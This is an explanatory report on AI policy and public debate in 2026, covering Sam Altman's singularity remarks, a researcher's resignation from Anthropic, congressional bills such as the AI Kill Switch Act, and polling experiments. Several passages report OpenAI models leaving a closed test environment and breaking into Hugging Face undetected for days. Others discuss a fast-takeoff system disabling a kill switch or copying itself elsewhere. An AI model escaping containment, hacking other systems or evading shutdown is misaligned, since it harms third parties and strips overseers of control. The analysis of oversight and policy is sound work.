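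With that qualification, the remark is close to the previous year's essay. Another interview in August suggests that he did not mean AI had already overtaken people. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he considered the smartest people about as smart as the smartest models, and thought this was about to change. He also said the economy had so much inertia that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He can consistently believe that AI is transforming research while most businesses carry on as before, but few people who heard that the singularity had arrived would have guessed this was his view.

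### The break-in at Hugging Face

Days before the episode came out, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment during a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face. The incident was frightening even without talk of a singularity. The computer scientist Cal Newport collected some of the coverage, including an Associated Press story that mentioned James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, and called the incident a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of an existential threat.

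Reporters then linked Altman's statement to the break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported, in the line under its headline, that he had spoken days after his company's technology hacked another company "on its own". Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), in *Fortune*, said it was easy to see why Altman might have a point and gave the break-in as the reason. Hoque's *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* combined the two events into one story about a creature that escapes and a maker who celebrates. Neither ABC nor *Fortune* quoted Altman offering the break-in as evidence for his claim.

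The break-out would have been weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, because a model that is good at hacking may break out of a badly sealed test either way. The models were trying to complete a test that people had set, and they did not train a successor or make themselves more capable. The software writer Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compared the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blamed the companies' inadequate controls. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Al Jazeera that the attack went on for several days before OpenAI's staff realised that the model had reached the open internet. That is a serious failure of monitoring, but it does not show how fast the next model will arrive.

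The break-in has some bearing on self-improvement because it showed that agents can pursue a long, difficult task without help, as automated researchers would have to. Coding agents had already shown this in less alarming ways.

The incident looked like stronger evidence of a singularity than it was, partly because of how people defined the term. ABC and Al Jazeera described the singularity as hard to control. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the sandbox and losing control of the AI would be one part of the singularity. The other part would be an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. He said this had not happened, and OpenAI had been able to shut the models down. Under a definition like Jackson's, any escape from a test is a partial singularity. But people can lose control of an AI that is not improving at all.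 I. J. Good also thought people might keep control of an improving AI.

The break-in is also more likely than Altman's remark to have influenced Congress. On 23 July, two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to build in a way to slow or shut down dangerous models. That was after OpenAI's disclosure but two days before the podcast. The sponsors may have been working on the bill before either event.

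### What readers of the coverage would have learned

Reporters differed on what Altman had announced. Two later articles in the table, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (6 August) and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, discuss his remark alongside those of other technology leaders.

| Report | Meaning given to "singularity" | Idea that the change is gradual | Outside experts on the claim |
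|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | AI can improve itself, bringing rapid progress that may be hard to control | Absent | None |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | AI surpasses humans | Present, from the 2025 essay | Jackson, who disagreed |
| Al Jazeera | AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes hard to control | Present, in paraphrase | Ó hÉigeartaigh, who disagreed |
| Axios | Machines begin to accelerate their own evolution | Absent | None |
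| The Week | People can't keep up with AI's self-improvement | Present, from a columnist | Several, mostly sceptical |

The ABC article is the most likely to have misled people. It reported that Altman "claims" AI has reached the threshold at which it can improve itself, but none of its quotations from him mention self-improvement. ABC supplied that definition of the singularity, and a reader would naturally take it for his. The network's video item from the same day, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026), gave the word a different meaning in its headline. The video item also dropped the "like" from the quotation, which made an offhand remark sound like a declaration. Someone who saw both could have concluded that AI was now improving itself and had also surpassed human intelligence.

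*Fortune* gave its readers a fairer picture, because its headline said that an expert did not accept the break-in as proof. Al Jazeera reported both that Altman meant something gradual and that Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, thought "We aren't there yet". Ó hÉigeartaigh was using a more demanding definition than Altman's, under which AI must be transforming civilisation in ways people cannot control or predict. The two men could therefore agree about everything AI had done by July and still disagree about whether the singularity had begun.

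Whether Altman was right depends largely on the definition of the singularity. By Axios' definition, which requires only that AI has begun to speed up AI progress, he was probably right, at least for some companies. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. By *Fortune*'s definition he was wrong, as his own comparison of people and models in August implies.

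### Foothills, exponentials and a dismissal

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described much the same progress in different terms, telling a company conference in May that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The phrase suggests that the singularity is still ahead. Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred it to Altman's wording because AI was already producing breakthroughs in mathematics and taking over much programming, but it is still vague about how far away the singularity is.

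In a late July post that Axios quoted, Elon Musk repeated his own claim and gave as his reason that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That is true, but it doesn't show that the singularity has begun. Computers have been superhuman at chess since the 1990s, and being superhuman at many tasks is far from being superhuman at nearly all of them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "the AI exponential", which is more careful because it describes a rate of growth and doesn't imply that anyone has crossed a threshold. But Anthropic's stated expectations are at least as dramatic as OpenAI's, so a policymaker who judged the companies by their vocabulary would wrongly think Anthropic expected less. Anthropic says that its model Claude already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark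 (2026) wrote in May, in *Import AI 458*, that people "might soon" build a system able to develop its own successor, which would start recursive self-improvement and transform the economy.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", according to The Week. These are separate subjects, so even a good argument against machine consciousness would not weaken the case for an intelligence explosion.

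The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a position between these. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought current systems lacked the ability to keep learning. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. His statement is more useful than any of the announcements because he names a missing ability that people can look for.

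### The Google restructuring

On 6 August, Axios reported on leadership changes at Google as well as remarks about the singularity. Google had announced on 5 August that Hassabis would hand day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 5, 2026* (2026) reports that he and three other leading researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, were founding a company called Discovery Loop. The company would run thousands of automated experiments, at first to improve its own algorithms and later to work on chips, biology and materials. Google was investing in the company and providing a year of computing power.

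The newsletter joked that the singularity had begun "reorganizing its own org chart". Axios called the upheaval "the clearest institutional evidence yet" that the people building AI saw something extraordinary coming.

This has some merit as a statement about what these people believe. Leaving a senior post at Google to automate research is a much bigger commitment than talking about it, and investors were risking their own money on the plan. Hassabis had also told staff that AGI felt "close at hand". People who thought automated research was decades away would probably not behave like this.

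But much of it has ordinary explanations. After 27 years at one company, a researcher may want to start another, especially when investors are eager to fund it. Hassabis was giving up management for science, which many scientists would like to do whatever they thought about AGI. The departures also count slightly against the idea that the loop was closing at Google. If it were about to close there, four of the company's best researchers would have had a strong reason to stay with its chips and models. Perhaps they thought a small company would get there sooner, or that Google's investment gave them the advantages of both a small company and Google, but the announcement doesn't make clear which.

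Even experts' sincere beliefs are only indirect evidence about AI. Discovery Loop planned to build automated research, which suggests that its founders did not think anyone had finished doing so. Google's October report of no significant acceleration deserves more weight than the restructuring because it is based on measurements.

Axios included most of the necessary caution. It said that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, that people still chose the research goals and checked the results, and that daily life might take far longer to change than the laboratories. But it ended by saying that AI's architects increasingly believed the event horizon was behind them. Hassabis's reference to foothills and Clark's "might soon" don't support that claim.

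### Whether Altman redefined the word

Critics can argue that Altman took a word for a sudden break and applied it to steady progress. Vinge expected existing models of human affairs to fail, and Good expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Gentle Singularity*, wonders "become routine, and then table stakes", so almost any year in which AI improves would count as part of the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed that people could therefore treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. It is hard to think of anything that would show Altman to be wrong, except AI progress stopping. Gary Marcus complained that none of the chief executives making such announcements had defined their terms. This was a little unfair to Altman, whose essay comes close to a definition, although podcast listeners didn't have the essay in front of them.

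Altman's defenders also have a reasonable case. The idea of a gentle curve predates him, since Kurzweil's singularity was also a finite curve that only looked vertical. Films such as *The Matrix* have left many people expecting a machine that becomes conscious and takes over. An official who waits for something that obvious may miss a large change that arrives in small steps. Bostrom's version of the black-hole comparison supports this point, because someone who falls past the event horizon notices nothing unusual at the time but cannot return. The first year after the essay went roughly as Altman had described. Systems capable of new insights arrived in 2026, as he had forecast, while most people's daily lives changed little. Writing in *Forbes*, the technology executive Robert Szczerba thought Altman might be right about a gentler singularity but saw no evidence of a runaway cycle or a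 point of no return.

The defence holds for Altman's description of AI progress but not for his use of the word "singularity". Someone who wants to correct a misleading picture should avoid the word that evokes it, as Amodei does. Altman used it in a sentence short enough for a headline, and ABC's readers read about a threshold but not about the gradual approach to it.

Altman has not used the term consistently either. In July he said the singularity was under way, but on 6 December 2026 he told *The a16z Show*, a podcast by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that "we are on the eve of the singularity", which implies that it had not yet begun. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, defined the singularity as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it, while Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, defined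 it in *Newsweek* as AI transcending human control and comprehension. Altman's two statements conflict under either definition.

In the same interview he talked about a moment when people would "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for them. His essay had described a smooth curve instead of this sudden and dangerous step. He may have changed his mind after a summer in which his company's models broke into another company, and if so, it is to his credit. He told his hosts he was a natural-born accelerationist who had come to believe, with regret, that companies need common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself.

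## The September 2026 warnings and the response in Washington

Altman's remark in July 2026 that people were in the singularity mostly produced headlines. Six weeks later, after a young researcher resigned from Anthropic, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI. But the main bills they promoted predated the resignation, and none had become law by early December.

### A roundtable in April

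Some members had been worried since the spring. On 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with executives and academics. In *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), Rep. Eric Burlison's office had invited the public a week earlier and promised a live stream. The headline of an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek, *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI*, also mentioned angst and fears of "destruction", and may have led readers to picture a closed meeting. Most of Congress was busy with surveillance law, the war with Iran and the budget of the Department of Homeland Security.

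According to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026), Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened the roundtable with a speech about winning the competition with China and warned that red tape only slows American companies down. The organisers hadn't planned to discuss destruction, but Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI was going to kill people, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

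Besides extinction, members asked about chatbots handling sensitive government data, pornographic deepfakes, AI's energy use, and military systems that might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force. Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared there would be "a revolution on our hands" once voters felt AI's effects. Many members brought up Mythos, so Anthropic's claim about the model's hacking ability seems to have alarmed them more than talk of a singularity.

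### Bills that came before the resignation

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Moran had agreed at the 2025 hearing on China that an AI able to build its own successors was a critical red line. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office cited the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical".

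The break-in didn't prompt the bill, however. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders. The incident helped the sponsors promote a bill they had already written. By 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu was using further break-ins by AI agents to argue that Congress should pass it before the end of the year, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

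That summer, employees of the leading laboratories also asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In his newsletter, Clark counted about 1,337 signatories, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Google. They were concerned about AI that does AI research, so their request was closer to I. J. Good's argument than the kill switch bill was.

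In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI a list of questions about the break-in. They asked, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). The Democrats also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but as the minority party they needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange it.

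On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He had been moving toward this position since March, when he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited the 2023 pause letter in support. The letter had led to no law in Congress when it was new, but Sanders could still use it three years later as evidence that experts were on his side.

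### Jacob Coxon's post

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. He was 27 and had worked on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes his claim that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he expected systems that could soon hack anything and transform any field overnight, terms used to describe a fast takeoff.

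His argument was more measured than those lines suggest. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explained that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, but didn't call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone. CTech reported that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

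Coxon also gave up money to leave. He told Axios that he had quit two months before he would have received any of his shares (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), so he had nothing to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

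Coxon and Hubinger were describing different periods, so combining Coxon's date with Hubinger's number produces a forecast that neither man made. Coxon's "end of the decade" was little more than three years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. If Hubinger's 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 3 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2029. Hubinger may think the risk comes early, and even a 3 per cent chance of extinction would be appalling.

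None of the four offered measurements. Their posts are good evidence for Coxon's main claim, that some people who build AI fear it, but posts from three colleagues who chose to reply don't show how many others agree. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, and there is no record of past extinctions to check it against. His statement that Anthropic has no plan deserves more weight, because he runs the work and would know if there were one.

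The Associated Press reported that the post had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Fortune later put its views above 150 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted "over 100 million accounts" among the voices showing that the public was now open to warnings of an AI apocalypse. But some of those accounts must have belonged to people who saw the post and disagreed with Coxon.

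### The reaction in Congress

Three days after the post, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

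Congressional leaders did not share the panic. Johnson gave no sign of planning a broad law on AI, and the House was due to meet for only four more days before the midterm elections. Many Democrats talked about AI as something to take up in 2027 if they won a majority.

Some Democrats were unpersuaded as well. Speaking anonymously, a ranking member (the senior minority-party member of a committee) said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. This rule of thumb has some merit, because most predictions of catastrophe fail. But it relies on judging the kind of person who makes the claim, and it would have led a lawmaker in 2025 to dismiss forecasts of AI progress that turned out to be nearly right. Prior (2026) reported in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* that some Republicans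 were sceptical because they doubted the motives of the industry leaders who were warning about AI.

News coverage overstated what the letter achieved. The Associated Press reported that Sanders agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, without mentioning that he had announced the bill five days before Coxon posted. Solender listed Lieu's bill among the ideas that members had floated "since", though it dated from July. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the letter with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill, but even if it did, three senators are far short of a majority.

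### What the proposals would do

People can support the kill switch bill without expecting an intelligence explosion. The bill would require the largest AI developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so, starting with milder steps where those were enough. Companies would have to report serious incidents and preserve the records, and they could challenge orders in court. Roll Call (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and up to $20 million a day for one that ignores a shutdown order.

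Lieu's best argument for the bill was that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," which is persuasive whatever one thinks about superintelligence. He pointed to the Commerce Department's earlier decision to shut down two Anthropic models whose hacking abilities worried officials. The department had used an export law because no law existed for the purpose.

The bill assumes that somebody will notice a dangerous system in time. Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had been doing, and a switch can't help until somebody knows to use it. For the switch to work, the developer must also control every copy of the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. And in a very fast takeoff, a system far better than people at hacking might disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere before anyone used it. The bill therefore suits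 AI that is sometimes dangerous but still weaker than its developers.

The bill's supporters want different things from it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network had told the House in 2025 about a race of "humanity against time". He now said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that the bill would let American AI accelerate. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI called the bill a great step but said the risk of extinction from superintelligence needed more work.

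Sanders and Casar's bill would stop development rather than only make it possible to stop a system. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence abroad.

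Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly. The definition includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a wide range of tasks, and any that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matches people is usually called AGI rather than superintelligence. The best models of 2026 wrote software, proved theorems and did much of the work of AI research, so a court could plausibly find that some already qualified. The definition also separately covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

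Reporters described a narrower ban than the one in the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a ban on a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) likewise referred to AI that exceeds human capabilities. Neither article mentioned AI that merely matches people. The sponsors' own press release also referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", so the reporters were not solely to blame.

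Supporters of the bill have to believe that continued development could soon produce a system nobody can control, and that this danger outweighs the benefits of faster development. They don't have to believe that AI will improve itself. Supporters included current employees of AI companies, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". A critic could accept that the danger is real and still oppose the bill because China might continue development. The sponsors propose to address this with diplomacy and export controls, which would work only if China agreed or could not get enough chips.

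Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee on AI, which people can support with almost any view of AI progress. Such committees usually investigate and make recommendations, while bills still pass through the ordinary committees. Solender reported that Lieu had privately suggested one to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, who had not decided. Some members feared it would take over their own committees' business. The anonymous sceptic supported the idea because it would spare other committees' staff the work of learning about AI. The proposal has a good chance of passing because it appeals both to people who fear extinction and to people who want someone else to deal with AI, but it may achieve little.

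*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, recommends a committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research and development, a threat it calls "time-sensitive". This is the only one of the four proposals aimed at the self-improvement loop itself. The case for it depends on the first premise of the argument for an explosion, that AI can do AI research, and on some reason to expect trouble soon. But a loop fast enough to justify a special committee may also outpace it, since the committee must first hold hearings, write a report and then persuade other committees to act.

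### The White House and the term "Super Intelligence"

President Trump wanted rapid AI development to continue. Cappelletti reported that Trump had resisted calls for more oversight even though Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were making them. His old ally Steve Bannon, who had signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, joined Sanders in September to urge the government to slow down. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, considered this perhaps the strangest sight of the week.

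On 29 September, a week after Oliphant's article, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that the White House had set dates for them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

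Companies can meet these dates without slowing AI development. An auditor could usefully find that a company ignores its own safety rules, but the commitments to hire auditors and form safety teams don't limit how capable a model may become or how much research AI may do. They are based on the assumption that well-run companies can manage the risk, which is the belief Coxon resigned over.

The Accord's title suggests more than that because of an executive order issued the same day. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general, without changing AI's legal definition. The official term therefore covers even a program that sorts an agency's mail.

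The order has little direct legal effect, since a company's duties depend on the definition in the statute. It matters more for public understanding. People had one term for AI of every kind and another for AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. The government now uses the second term for both. The companies have agreed to hire auditors, but a voter who hears of an accord on Super Intelligence may think they have agreed on what to do about AI that surpasses humans.

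Warnings also become harder to express. Someone who has just used "Super Intelligence" to renew a passport will find it odd that a senator wants to stop anyone from building it. Sanders and Casar spell it as one word and define it in their bill, but the two spellings sound the same on the radio. A poll on whether to ban superintelligence could also measure opinions about chatbots.

"Artificial intelligence" was already a vague term before the order, covering everything from chess programs to imaginary minds, and people coped partly by using narrower words when they needed them. "Singularity" gradually lost its precision as speakers stretched it to suit what they wanted to announce. The administration did the same to "superintelligence" in a day, so officials and reporters who want to discuss the original idea will now have to spell it out.

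### What had changed by December

The table separates measures in force from promises and proposals.

| Status in early December 2026 | Measure | Practical effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Executive order on the term "Super Intelligence" | Federal agencies use a different word for AI |
| Promised | White House Accord: safety teams and auditors by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January | Six companies have deadlines, but the commitments are voluntary |
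| Proposed as bills | AI Kill Switch Act; ban on superintelligence, with a Department of AI; data-centre moratorium | None |
| Suggested | Select committee; joint select committee on automated AI research; special session | None |

The only one of these measures in force changed a word, but policymakers gave the issue much more attention than that suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee the day after the Accord, and the House continued to hold hearings. At a hearing on 2 December, members of a House Oversight subcommittee suggested that existing law might be enough to deal with AI-driven attacks, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Burlison, the chairman from April, was among those who spoke. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announces another hearing for 10 December, on whether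 America is ready for a major incident.

### Why this warning and not an earlier one

Lichtenberg compared Coxon's post with earlier ones. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", posted when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post drew at least 16 times as many views as Leike's. Coxon was blunter and gave a date, which must have helped. But the message alone can't explain the difference, since Geoffrey Hinton, who has far better credentials, had been warning of catastrophe since 2023.

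The summer's security incidents probably explain much of it. They came between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's and gave people a concrete example of AI getting out of its makers' control. Lieu and Sanders both cited them before Coxon posted, and the Associated Press mentioned them when it reported his resignation. Hubinger's reply also mattered because it let reporters write that a senior scientist still at Anthropic agreed.

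Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres. Several polling organisations found that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to restrict data centres that summer. The backlash helps explain why politicians in both parties felt safe criticising AI companies. It explains the timing poorly, because opinion had turned months before September and people mostly worried about electricity bills rather than extinction.

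There is less evidence that fear for jobs drove the reaction. Min's talk of revolution in April suggests that some members were thinking about the economy. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes an April package of more than twenty proposals that included support for workers. But neither the kill switch bill nor the ban on superintelligence is about employment. If jobs had been the main concern in September, members would presumably have promoted bills on wages or retraining.

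The midterm elections help explain why members of Congress talked a lot about AI but did little, though not why they chose AI as the subject. Candidates had a reason to speak, and Sanders told them they had "got to start talking about it now". Members had little time to legislate, and Democrats could gain more by promising action than by sharing credit for a law with Republicans.

Some of the reaction may also have been self-reinforcing. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one. Members of Congress who saw colleagues calling for action had a reason to do the same whether or not they had read Coxon's argument, so the number of statements is a poor measure of how many members he convinced.

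The week after Coxon's post, Johnson planned to bring one AI-related bill, on data centres, to the House floor. This suggests that the House leadership took concerns about data centres more seriously than other concerns about AI.

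## What experiments and polls show about public opinion

Members of Congress who called for action on AI in September 2026 could cite polls in which most Americans were worried about it. Polls measure what people think but are a poor guide to why, because everyone who answers has lived through the same news. Experiments are a better guide, because researchers randomly assign groups of people to read different things and then ask everyone the same questions. Any difference between the groups' answers must come from the reading or from chance.

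### What extinction headlines do to readers

O'Shaughnessy warned in 2023 that talk of superintelligence could draw effort away from AI's existing harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this worry on ordinary readers. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits.

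Reading headlines about an AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of one but did not reduce their concern about present harms. They worried much more about biased decisions and lost jobs than about the end of humanity, even after reading those headlines.

These experiments are the best available evidence on whether raising one fear reduces the other, and they count against the critics' view of how readers feel. They only partly address O'Shaughnessy's complaint, which was mainly about officials' limited time, something the experiments did not measure. Participants also saw only a few headlines, far less than three years of news coverage.

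### Telling people a date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people react more strongly to AI when they expect it sooner. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. A fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

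Taken together, the groups that read a date became slightly more worried about unemployment, but their views on policy hardly changed. Only the 2060 group on its own showed a statistically significant rise in worry about losing jobs, and Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than 2026. UC Merced reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result. The safer interpretation is that any date raised worry a little and that an earlier date made no clear difference.

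The experiment tested whether a forecast changed how worried people were, and the university's headline goes further than that. The polling firm YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, and 36 per cent of those with jobs were already very or somewhat concerned that they would lose their job, hours or pay because of AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both gave dates only a few years away. Menon and Zhang's result suggests that a near date does not by itself persuade the public, and may even make a forecast less believable. However, the texts in their experiment were about jobs and did not mention extinction or AI that improves itself. The experiment also took place in 2024, before people had seen AI agents finish long programming tasks, so the result might be different now.

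### A small test of the pause letter

In April 2023, two weeks after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter came out, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Each person was randomly given one of three versions of the question. The plain version got 57 per cent support. A version that mentioned the letter, its signatories and their fear of "profound risks" got 61 per cent, and one that added the critics' reply got 60 per cent. With only about 330 people per version, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

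An earlier YouGov poll, taken just after the letter appeared, used the same wording as the second version, and 69 per cent supported a pause. Within about a week, support had fallen by eight points, possibly because the news had faded or because different questions came before this one. That drop was larger than the difference the letter's argument made in the experiment.

### Fear and willingness to act

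In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people to see which had the most potential to mobilise them. Risks to jobs and to children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and his colleagues work in advocacy and wanted a strategy for building public pressure on governments, so their result is best read as campaign research. But they believe that AI could cause human extinction, and they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Their result is somewhat more credible because they would presumably have preferred to find that the same warnings worked on other people.

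Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by saying that people avoid reminders of their own death, find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, and underestimate exponential growth. The last reason is directly relevant to the intelligence explosion. A reader with no feel for repeated doubling will find *AI 2027* unrealistic from about the middle onwards, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why its press attention did not lead to public action. The explanation is plausible, but the message test only ranked the themes and could not show which of these reasons was responsible.

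Jacob Coxon's resignation post ten months later was about extinction and spread very widely, but it isn't a clear counterexample. People who saw the post didn't necessarily join a campaign, and the summer's break-ins had by then made the danger less abstract. Trippenbach and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news stories about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

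### An evening at Harvard

Headlines and short messages persuade people less than an hour of argument does. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares himself gave the talk. He is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, a physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

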